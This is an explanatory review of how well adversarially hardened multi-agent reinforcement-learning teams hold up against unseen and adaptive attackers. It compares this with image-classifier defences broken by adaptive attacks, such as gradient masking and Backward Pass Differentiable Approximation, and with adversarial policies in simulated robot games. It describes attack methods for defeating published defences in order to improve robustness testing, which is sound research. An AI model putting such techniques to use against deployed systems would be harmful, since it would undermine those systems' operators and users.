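# Generalization of robust multi-agent training to unseen and adaptive attackers

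## Hardened teams, new attackers and the gap between them

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents to work as a team. Each agent controls one member, such as a robot in a swarm, a traffic light or a soldier in a video game, and all the agents learn by trial and error from a single shared reward. A team that has only practised with reliable partners can collapse when one member misbehaves. Researchers therefore harden some teams by training them alongside simulated attackers, which take over a member or tamper with the information it receives, until the rest of the team learns to cope.

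Hardening trains a team against particular attackers. Someone trying to break the finished team can use a different attacker, and may even develop it using a copy of the team. The team's performance then depends on how well its robustness generalizes to the new attacker. Measuring this requires careful definitions, because the result depends on which attackers are included and on whether the measure is for the typical attacker or the worst one.

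### The team and the ways in

The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as follows. The world has a state that no agent sees in full. At each time step, every agent receives its own observation, adds it to a private history of its observations and actions, and picks an action using its policy, a rule that turns histories into action probabilities. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agents' combined actions, and every agent gets the same reward. The team tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less.

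During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's data, but afterward each agent has only its own observations. QMIX, a widely used algorithm of this kind, gives each agent a network that scores its available actions. During training, a second network combines those scores into an estimate of the whole team's reward.

An attacker can interfere with such a team in three ways. It can replace an agent's chosen action. It can alter an agent's observations, which leads the agent's own policy to choose a bad action. Where teammates communicate, it can change or forge their messages. The agent under attack is called the compromised agent or, in several papers, the victim.

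Most experiments use small simulated worlds. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent commands one unit in a battle against the game's scripted opponent, sees only what lies within a fixed range, and shares a reward for damage, kills and victory. The usual score is the percentage of battles won. In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid collecting food. They can collect an item only if the agents next to it have enough combined strength, so some items need several agents. The multi-agent particle environments are simple two-dimensional worlds in which point-like agents cover landmarks, chase one another or exchange signals.

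### An early attack on one agent

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) also used SMAC in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented as the first study of attackers against cooperative teams of this kind. They attacked a team trained with QMIX and no defence, in five-against-five battles. The attacker could change only what one of the team's five units observed.

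The attack had two steps. First, Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second policy to choose the actions of the compromised unit that would hurt its team most, while the other four units kept their original policies. They then searched for a small change to the unit's 96 observation features that would make its own network pick the harmful action. Some harmful actions are hard to induce this way, so the training in the first step penalized the second policy for choosing them.

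To measure the first step on its own, they let the attacker control the unit's actions directly. The undisturbed team averaged a reward of 20 and won 99.8% of its games in the results table (98.9% in the abstract). When a compromised unit acted at random, the reward fell to 11.1 and the win rate to 3.4%. The learned policy reduced them to about 9.4 and zero. Corrupting observations alone did almost as much damage as direct control. The unit typically hid until its side had nearly lost, then walked into enemy range and died.

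The collapse in win rate is less dramatic than it looks. The sides were equal, so any unit that stops fighting leaves four against five, and random behaviour was already enough to lose nearly every game. The reward distinguishes a useless teammate (11.1) from a hostile one (9.4) somewhat better. A less noticed result is more relevant to new attackers. When Lin and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack from research on image classifiers, to the same unit's observations, the team still won 28.7% of its games, so testing with that attack alone would have considerably overstated the team's robustness.

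### The robust value and the generalization gap

Write π for the policies of the whole team and ρ for the attacker's policy. The team's value is the reward it can expect when both are at work:

V(π, ρ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive time steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. In SMAC, one can read V as the win rate.

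A threat model states what the attacker can change, how often, what it knows and what it wants. It also sets the attack budget, such as the number of actions the attacker may force in an episode or the size of the change it may make to an observation. Together these conditions define a set P of allowed attackers. The team's robust value is its value against the worst of them:

robust value of π = min over ρ in P of V(π, ρ)

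Max-min training tries to find the team policy for which this number is highest:

max over π of ( min over ρ in P of V(π, ρ) )

In practice the inner minimum is out of reach, and the team trains against some attacker, ρ_train, that stands in for it. The generalization gap is the difference between the two:

gap = V(π, ρ_train) − min over ρ in P of V(π, ρ)

The gap cannot be negative if the training attacker is in P. It is zero when no attacker in P harms the finished team more than the training attacker does. Enlarging P can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a team with no gap under one threat model may have a large gap under a wider one.

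Placing no limits on the attacker can make adversarial training pointless in a cooperative task. If a foraging item needs every agent and the compromised one refuses to help, the others cannot collect it under any policy, so every team scores the same and there is nothing to learn. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which naive adversarial training in cooperative games rewards agents for sabotaging their own side, which blocks the task and halts learning. The paper proposes allowing only policies that would be optimal alongside some possible partner. This rules out pure sabotage, but it also excludes some attackers that a real adversary could send, so a good score under the restriction does not show that a team can withstand them.

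Some researchers measure robustness by average reward rather than minimum reward. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as expected reward over a distribution of disturbances. That suits sensor noise and broken motors, which aren't chosen to exploit a team's weaknesses. Against an attacker who chooses the disturbance, the average is only as reliable as the guess about what they will choose. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, asked that research on agents that join unfamiliar teammates state the distribution from which new adversaries come and how diverse they are.

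### A worked example

Suppose a team defends a site with two entrances and has three policies to choose from. There are two attackers, one for each entrance, and the entries below are the team's values.

| Team policy | Left attacker | Right attacker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guard right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hedge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A team that trains only against the left attacker will learn to guard left, since that scores 0.9 against this attacker and the alternatives score 0.6 and 0.1. If its designers also test it only against the left attacker, they will report 0.9. Its robust value is 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.8 that more tests against the left attacker would not reveal.

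Retraining the team against each new attacker can produce an endless cycle. The attacker learns its best response, the policy that does best against a given fixed opponent, and switches to the right entrance. The team then learns its own best response and guards right, so the attacker goes back to the left. Each round looks like progress because the team improves from 0.1 to 0.9 against its current attacker, but its worst case stays at 0.1. The team never picks the hedge because it is only second best against either attacker alone.

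The hedge has the best worst case of the three, at 0.6, and its gap is zero. Choosing between the two guards by coin flip is worse, averaging 0.5 against either attacker. A team that trains against both attackers together can find the hedge if neither appears too often. If the left attacker appears with probability x, guarding left is worth 0.1 + 0.8x, which exceeds 0.6 when x is above 0.625. By symmetry, guarding right is better than the hedge when x is below 0.375. The hedge is the best response between those limits. If 70% of attacks come from the left attacker, guarding left is worth 0.66, so a team that maximizes its average reward will choose it and keep its worst case of 0.1. Training against a population of attackers, as ROMANCE does, therefore helps only if the mixture puts enough weight on the attacks that the team currently handles badly.

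The figure of 0.6 also holds only for these two attackers. The table does not show how well the hedge would work against an attacker that strikes both entrances or jams the guards' radios.

### What a trained attacker can establish

In the example, one can read the worst case off a table. Real policies are neural networks with millions of possible opponents, so testers have to search for a damaging one, usually by training it.

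This is easier than it sounds if the team is a frozen defender, one whose policies no longer change. Its members still react to events, but with fixed probabilities, so the attacker can treat them as part of the environment. The attacker observes the situation and picks an action (or a corrupted observation, or a message). The frozen teammates and the game respond, and the attacker receives the negative of the team's reward. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single learner, for which standard algorithms exist. Lin and colleagues used this reduction in 2020, and Li, Guo and colleagues used it to prove that a worst-case attacker exists for any fixed team in their model. The problem's state also includes the teammates' private histories, because these affect their next moves, and an attacker that cannot see those histories faces a harder search. The reduction no longer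 applies when team and attacker train at the same time, because each one's environment changes as the other learns, as in the cycle between the two entrances.

Reinforcement learning does not promise to find the optimum, however. Whatever attacker it returns is one member of P, and the minimum over P can only be as low or lower:

V(π, ρ_found) ≥ min over ρ in P of V(π, ρ)

A trained attacker gives an upper bound on the team's robust value. If the team wins 80% of its games against that attacker, then, leaving aside sampling error, its worst-case win rate is at most 80% and could be far lower. A successful attack proves that the team has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the search for it was poor.

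In small games, researchers can calculate the true worst case and check how much of it a search misses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this for two-player games in *Approximate Exploitability*, measuring how much a policy loses to its best possible opponent, which is called its exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, the exact exploitability of a player who acts at random was 4.74, summed over both seats. An opponent that learned with a neural network found 4.07 of this, or 86%. A version that stored its values in a table found 4.72, so most of the shortfall came from the network's approximation.

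In larger poker games, neither the learned opponent nor a search method with a hand-written poker rule was stronger in general. Against a player who always calls, the learned opponent found 1.61 of a possible 2.33, and the search method found 2.31. Against a random player, the learned opponent found 8.71 of a possible 8.80, and the search method found 5.69. A tester does better to run several methods and report the lowest value for the team that any of them reaches. The same caution applies to opponents that compute their replies by sampling. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses exploiters that respond to a small number of samples from a policy, and it reports their results as lower bounds on exploitability, which are equivalent to upper bounds on robust value.

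### How a test attacker can differ

An unseen attacker is one that was absent from the training of the defence under test. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a weak sense, calling the attacks in its evaluation unseen because they come from different random seeds than those used in training, though it also tests each team against attacks of quite different design. Five differences between training and test attackers are worth distinguishing.

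The attacker may use a different algorithm to pursue the same goal. For example, in 2020 the fast gradient sign method and the two-step attack both corrupted one unit's observations, but one was much more effective.

An unseen attacker may have a different objective. Many attacks on cooperative teams pick the actions with the lowest estimated value for the team. Lee and colleagues built one to stop teammates from influencing each other. It splits the team into two groups, masks the observations through which the groups see each other, and sometimes replaces actions with those least tied to what the other group is doing. The rows below come from their cross-play table, which covers every defence against every attack, and show win rates in percent on the SMAC map with eight marines on each side. WALL is a team hardened against Wolfpack, an action attack that hits one agent and then others around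 it. EGA is an older action attack, and IBAL is the new defence.

| Team | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without hardening | 92.8 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| WALL | 96.5 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 97.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 |

WALL's training carried over well to EGA, another attack on actions that aims for low value. It helped very little against the interaction-breaking attack, where WALL scored 13.5% and a team with no hardening scored 7.3%, a difference within the spread between training runs. The gap for WALL is therefore at least 72 points once P includes the new attack. The table doesn't show which change caused the drop, since the new attack has a different objective, also targets observations and can involve up to half the team. IBAL's own 88.4% was measured against its training attack, as WALL's 85.5% was, so it doesn't show how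 well IBAL would do against a new one.

A test attacker may also have a different budget from the training attacker, either in the size of its disturbances or in the number of agents it disturbs. Li, Mao and colleagues compared small disturbances to every agent with larger ones to a single agent, in simulations of robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. A team's robustness to one poorly predicted its robustness to the other. The same was true across disturbances to observations, to actions and to the environment. These results show that these kinds of robustness are separate properties. The study ran 82,620 evaluations, but the teams in these comparisons had trained without attackers, so it leaves mostly open how much hardening against one disturbance helps with another.

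There is more direct evidence about changes of attack channel. Li, Guo and colleagues tested RMAAC, a defence designed for corrupted observations, and found that it coped with those but failed when the attacker took over an agent's actions. We should expect some asymmetry, because corrupting one agent's observations can hurt the team only through that agent's actions, so an attacker with full control of those actions can do at least as much harm. A team with a high robust value against the action attacker is therefore also protected against the observation attacker on the same agent, but the reverse does not follow. This argument requires the true robust value, however, and experimenters have only an upper bound on it.

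The last difference is whether the attacker adapts to the defence. A transferred attacker trains against one team and then faces another without further training, while an adaptive attacker is designed or trained against the defence it will face. In the two-entrance example, an attacker trained against a team guarding right will come from the left, and a team guarding left will beat it easily. That win is little evidence that the team is robust, and researchers on image classifiers eventually wrote rules for adaptive testing because so many of their defences had passed tests of this sort. Transferred attackers are still useful for a first check that takes little compute, since a team that loses even to them needs no further testing.

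An attacker can adapt before deployment or during an episode. Before deployment, it can play many practice games against a copy of the frozen team and adjust its policy after each one. During an episode, even a fixed policy can respond to what the attacker observes, continuing with a plan when the teammates follow it and changing course when they do not. Defenders with fixed policies can adapt during an episode too. Li, Guo and colleagues assume that the team's policies stay fixed under attack, but each agent bases its actions on its own history, so it can become more cautious with a teammate that behaves oddly.

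The difference shows up in the example if the team picks its entrance by coin flip. An attacker that has studied the team but must commit to a side before the flip can hold the team to 0.5 at best. An attacker that sees where the guards are standing before it chooses holds the team to 0.1 every time. Seeing the guards first gives the attacker no advantage against the hedge.

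## Image-classifier defences that adaptive attacks broke

Many published defences for image classifiers looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and scores each possible label. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network mislabels it.

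The most common threat model lets the attacker change each pixel by at most ε, called an L∞ limit. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.031. An L2 limit instead caps the combined size of the changes across the picture. A classifier's robust value is the share of pictures it labels correctly under every allowed change. As with teams, testing gives only an upper bound on this value.

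### Gradient attacks and training against them

An attacker with a copy of the network can compute its loss, a number that rises as the network gives less weight to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how fast. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Lin and colleagues tried on a StarCraft unit, moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

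x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and ∇L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The best direction may change as the pixels change, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and limits each pixel's total change to ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to train networks as well as to attack them. Their method, adversarial training, looks for network weights θ that solve

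min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes. This is max-min training with a loss in place of the reward and a fresh attack on each picture in place of an attacker's policy. PGD stands in for the inner maximum, and the choice of stand-in matters. When they trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted that narrow set of examples and showed no resistance to PGD.

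The next table gives the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 network, which trained against seven-step PGD, under different attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| PGD transferred from an undefended copy | 86.0 |
| PGD transferred from a separately hardened copy | 64.2 |
| FGSM, applied directly | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps, applied directly | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps, applied directly | 45.8 |

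A tester who used only the attack transferred from an undefended copy would have concluded that this network was almost invulnerable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify, a similarly trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. They also published their code and invited others to break both networks.

### Gradient masking

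After PGD became a standard test, some new defences seemed to withstand it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced much of this success to gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but leaves the network vulnerable.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. An attack that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow. However, a slightly larger change pushes the pixel over a rounding threshold and changes the network's input, and the new input may fool the network as easily as before. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who finds another way to estimate the direction can reach them.

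Rounding, numerical instability and randomness can all mask gradients. If a defence randomly resizes a picture each time it classifies it, a gradient computed at one size may mislead the attacker about the next. Some defences run a long chain of computations before classifying, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through them.

To attack defences that used rounding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the actual defence on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient on the backward pass. They named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For those that used long chains of computation, they rewrote the problem in variables that let them skip the unstable part.

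Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on the defences in nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models that the papers had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5% and 9% for two others. Defense-GAN, the partially broken defence, kept 55%. The two methods that did not mask gradients were Mądry's adversarial training, which kept 47%, and a variant of it, which kept 15% at about half the budget. The attacks did not lower the accuracy of either method below what its original paper had claimed.

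One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, is especially relevant to hardened teams because it involved training against an attacker. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would fail on such inputs, so they built a special attack. Against that attack, the encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Training the network against the same attack raised accuracy to 80%.

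Their results already showed that the direct attack was weak. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred unchanged cut it to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, so a good direct attack would have done at least as much damage. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy with the encoding alone then fell to 0%, and to 1% at half the budget. With adversarial training added, it fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without any encoding. In the terms used for teams, the generalization gap was at least 50 points, because training had prepared the network for an attack that often missed the damaging changes.

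### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks more often. The share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To check whether this was enough, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from recent papers at ICLR and two other leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on every one. They circumvented all thirteen with existing techniques. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

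Adaptive attacks also broke a defence that does nothing to hide the gradient. It trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels, which should make it harder for one change to fool them all. In the original evaluation, which used many attacks, accuracy was 48% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, but several of the attacks were near-copies of PGD, and PGD itself ran for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack three times from random starting points reduced it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, already misclassified picture and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced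 it to zero.

Five of the other breaks or partial breaks are easy to compare with it, since all six defences report accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Reported accuracy (%) | After the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48 | 0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 |
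| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50 | 32 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55 | 37 |

The last three defences in the table kept much of their accuracy, but adversarial training can account for it. Mixup inference blends each picture with others before classifying it, but its adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without any blending. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, scored below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network. The last defence also scored below standard adversarial training.

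k-Winners-Take-All did worse still. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the picture switch signals on and off and make the loss jagged. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random points around each picture, and almost nothing was left of the network's 50%. The designers had relied partly on transferred attacks. Even the best of these usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

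### Adversarial training and distortions it did not cover

Adversarial training withstood both rounds of re-testing, and it is still the most widely studied kind of defence, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks that needs no tuning (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*). RobustBench, the main public ranking of such defences, also uses AutoAttack as its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

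Robust classification remains unsolved on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an attack budget of 4 brightness levels, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. One of the better models, though not the top-ranked one, labelled 75.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack. The ranking also depends on the attack. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under 100-step PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

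Those figures all concern small L∞ changes, the same kind most of these networks were trained against. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks on distortions that were absent from training. They built attacks that add fog, snowflakes or patterned noise, warp the picture, or alter its compressed JPEG form, and they optimized each distortion to fool the network. They trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored each one relative to models trained against the attack in question, so a score of 100 means doing about as well as those models.

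An ordinary network averaged 14.0 on six unseen attacks. L∞ training with a budget of 4 levels raised this to 42.3, so robustness carried over to some extent. Increasing the budget to 32 levels raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on unseen attacks to 31.8. A tester choosing between these two networks by L∞ robustness alone would have picked the one that generalized worse. L2 training averaged 50.7 on the unseen attacks. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation and averaged 50.9, so adding a second attacker helped very little here.

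A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, used the full ImageNet collection and eight core attacks. After training against L∞ changes, a standard network, ResNet-50, had 38.9% accuracy against them. Its accuracy on the eight unseen attacks averaged 10.0%, compared with 1.6% for the undefended version, and ranged from 23.9% against a pattern of wood-like rings to 0.7% against coloured polygons. An attacker free to choose among the eight would reduce the network's accuracy to 0.7% or less. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.1% to 54.5%.

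Kaufmann and colleagues found that one large modern network with no adversarial training scored 0.0% against L∞ changes but 19.2% on the unseen attacks. The network also differed from the ResNet-50 in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it does show that an L∞ score is a poor guide to performance on other distortions.

### Rules for adaptive testing

Athalye and colleagues ended their paper with rules for evaluating a defence. Its designers should state a threat model, including what the attacker knows, and make a claim specific enough for others to refute, preferably with the code and the trained network. They should not make the defence look better by allowing the attacker little computation. The adaptive attack should come after the defence is complete, and any later change requires a new attack.

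They also recommended combining attacks picture by picture. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the pictures. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack gives 50%, but counting a picture as safe only if it survives both attacks gives zero.

Several of their checks can expose a weak attack even when there is no stronger attack to compare it with. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single large step, and an attacker with full access to the model should succeed at least as often as one without it. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. The success rate should rise as larger changes to the image are allowed, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the image with plain grey.

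Tramèr and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest attack that targets the whole defence and adding parts only when it fails. The attack should maximize a quantity whose increase brings it closer to success. Testers should run it until more steps stop helping, repeat it from several starting points, and include attacks that work on different principles. If the defence has random components, the attack should use gradients averaged over the randomness.

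In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues described their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues argued that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. They therefore treat attacks borrowed from earlier papers, including adaptive ones, as a preliminary check. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their hand-built attacks succeeded completely. Later re-tests of language-model defences followed the same approach.

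### How far the comparison with teams holds

The closest parallel with multi-agent training is the use of a weak attacker in training. Thermometer encoding did far worse against a better attack than against the attack used in its training, much as the WALL team did against the interaction-breaking attack. The causes differ somewhat, since thermometer encoding was trained under the right threat model but with a poor search for attacks, while WALL faced an attacker from a wider threat model than the one it was trained under.

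Gradient masking applies directly only when the attacker uses the gradient of an agent's own network to corrupt observations. An attacker that learns which actions to force doesn't need gradients through the team's networks. It can still fail for a related reason if the team's behaviour makes its reward so rare or erratic that it learns slowly, and a tester could mistake that failure for robustness.

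A failed attack is also harder to interpret when the target is a team rather than an image classifier. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This doesn't prove that they had found the worst change, but it gives a tester some reason to stop. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning learns from noisy episodes, and each restart is a whole training run, so testers can do far fewer restarts. In the poker experiments of Timbers and colleagues, two reasonable search methods differed widely in how much of the same player's weakness they found. A team that survives a handful of trained attackers has therefore passed a weaker test than a classifier that survives well-run PGD.

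A classifier sees one picture and answers once, so it cannot grow more cautious during an attack as a team can. The closest classifier defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Tramèr and colleagues broke one such defence, which had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, by making the network's class scores for the altered picture resemble those for an ordinary picture of another class. None of their adversarial examples triggered the detector. A compromised agent could similarly imitate a normal teammate, but imitation may weaken its attack more. The altered picture still got the wrong label, whereas an agent that behaves normally for most of an episode helps its team during that time. How much damage it can do in the remaining steps depends on the task.

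The unlimited-budget check doesn't transfer to teams either. Any classifier must fail once the attacker can replace the whole image, so a score above zero means the attack is weak. A team, however, may still win when an attacker fully controls one member, if the others can manage without it. In a foraging task that needs every agent, even the best possible team scores nothing. To judge a team's result, a tester therefore needs an estimate of the best score any team could achieve under the same attack, and classifier research offers no ready-made way to get one.

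## Retraining game agents against a known opponent: simulated robots and Go

Most of the defences in this section come from two-player games, where the attacker is the opponent rather than a compromised teammate. They matter for hardened teams because researchers retrained a defender against a known attacker and then trained a new attacker against the retrained defender.

In such a contest, the attacker chooses only its own moves, but those moves determine part of what the defender observes, so it doesn't need access to the defender's sensors or controls.

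### A robot that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots in four games: a penalty shootout, a race past a blocker, and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with human-shaped robots and one with four-legged robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues had trained the robots for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against older copies of its opponent.

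Gleave and colleagues froze each robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the robot. The opponent could see what the robot did but had no access to the robot's network. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

The clearest results come from the game You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to cross a finish line guarded by a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

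A blocker that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so not just any strange behaviour confused the runner. Gleave and colleagues also hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner that could not see its opponent beat the same adversary in 99% of games, although it lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time. The runner was therefore physically able to beat the adversary, and seeing the adversary was making it fall.

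The attack was weaker when the attacker had less freedom. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One human-shaped victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It also did much worse against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a four-legged attacker has fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim's observations.

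### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner in two ways, once against the adversary alone and once against a random mix of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. Both methods reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%. The runner retrained only against the adversary lost the ability to beat the ordinary blocker. The runner retrained against the mix kept more of that ability, but it still lost 57% of its games against the ordinary blocker, up from just under half before retraining.

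They then froze each retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it, with the same algorithm and powers as the first. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. A test against only the old adversary would have put the retrained runners' win rate at about 90%, but their true worst-case rate was at most about 14%. The generalization gap, as defined for teams, was therefore at least about 75 percentage points.

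Retraining changed how the attacker won. The new adversaries lay flat and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the defence had blocked one kind of attack and that training against many different adversaries might block more. This is plausible, but they retrained for only one round, and the new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the tripping attack may have been available from the start. Training an adversary took little compute, about eight hours on four processor cores.

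### Partial control and the danger of overfitting

In these experiments, the attacker decided everything its robot did. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, considered an attacker that has hijacked another agent but controls it only some of the time. At each step, the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its usual policy otherwise:

actual policy = (1 − ε) · usual policy + ε · attacker's policy

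Here ε is the attack budget. At ε = 1 the attacker has full control, as in the robot games, and at ε = 0 there is no attack. Whether the two agents were originally partners or rivals, the problem becomes a contest once one of them is under attack, because the attacker tries to minimize the defender's value.

A small budget limits the damage. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount on later rewards, Liu and colleagues prove that the attack cannot change the defender's value by more than

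2ε / (1 − γ)²

The guarantee is weak for long tasks, as the paper acknowledges. With γ = 0.99, the defender's value cannot exceed 100, but the bound for ε = 0.2 is 4,000. The bound is useful only when ε is below 0.005, meaning the attacker acts on fewer than one step in 200.

Giving the attacker less control also makes the attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, another set of wrestling games between simulated robots, Liu and colleagues compared an attacker with partial control (ε = 0.2) to one with full control that won equally often. The limited attacker caused a much smaller change in what the victim observed, so a defence that looks for a robot lying in a strange position could miss it.

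Liu and colleagues argue that retraining against one strong attacker can make a defender worse against others, because its policy overfits to that attacker. Two examples are the runner that got worse against the ordinary blocker and the two-entrance team, which stops guarding one entrance whenever it learns to guard the other.

### A fast attacker and a slow defender

Taking turns doesn't solve this, because each side can keep undoing the other's progress. Liu and colleagues instead let the attacker learn much faster than the defender, a method known as two-timescale training. The attacker finds nearly its best response before the defender has changed much. The defender then improves against roughly its current worst case, rather than an attacker suited to an older version of itself.

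The two-entrance example shows why the speeds matter. Leave out the hedge, and let the team guard left with probability p while the attack comes from the left with probability q. The team's value is

V = 0.9 − 0.8p − 0.8q + 1.6pq

The slope of V is 1.6(q − 0.5) with respect to p and 1.6(p − 0.5) with respect to q. The team follows the slope in p to raise V, and the attacker follows the slope in q to lower it. The highest V the team can guarantee is 0.5, by choosing p = 0.5.

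If both sides learn at the same speed, their strategies cycle, much as they did when the sides took turns. With small but finite learning steps, the cycles grow until p swings from 0 to 1 and back, and at each end the team's worst case is 0.1.

If the attacker learns 100 times faster, it changes sides soon after p crosses 0.5, and p swings over a narrower range, between about 0.45 and 0.55. The worst case then stays above roughly 0.46. If the attacker computes an exact best response before every update and the team's learning rate is 0.01, p stays within 0.008 of 0.5 after reaching it, and the worst case stays above 0.49.

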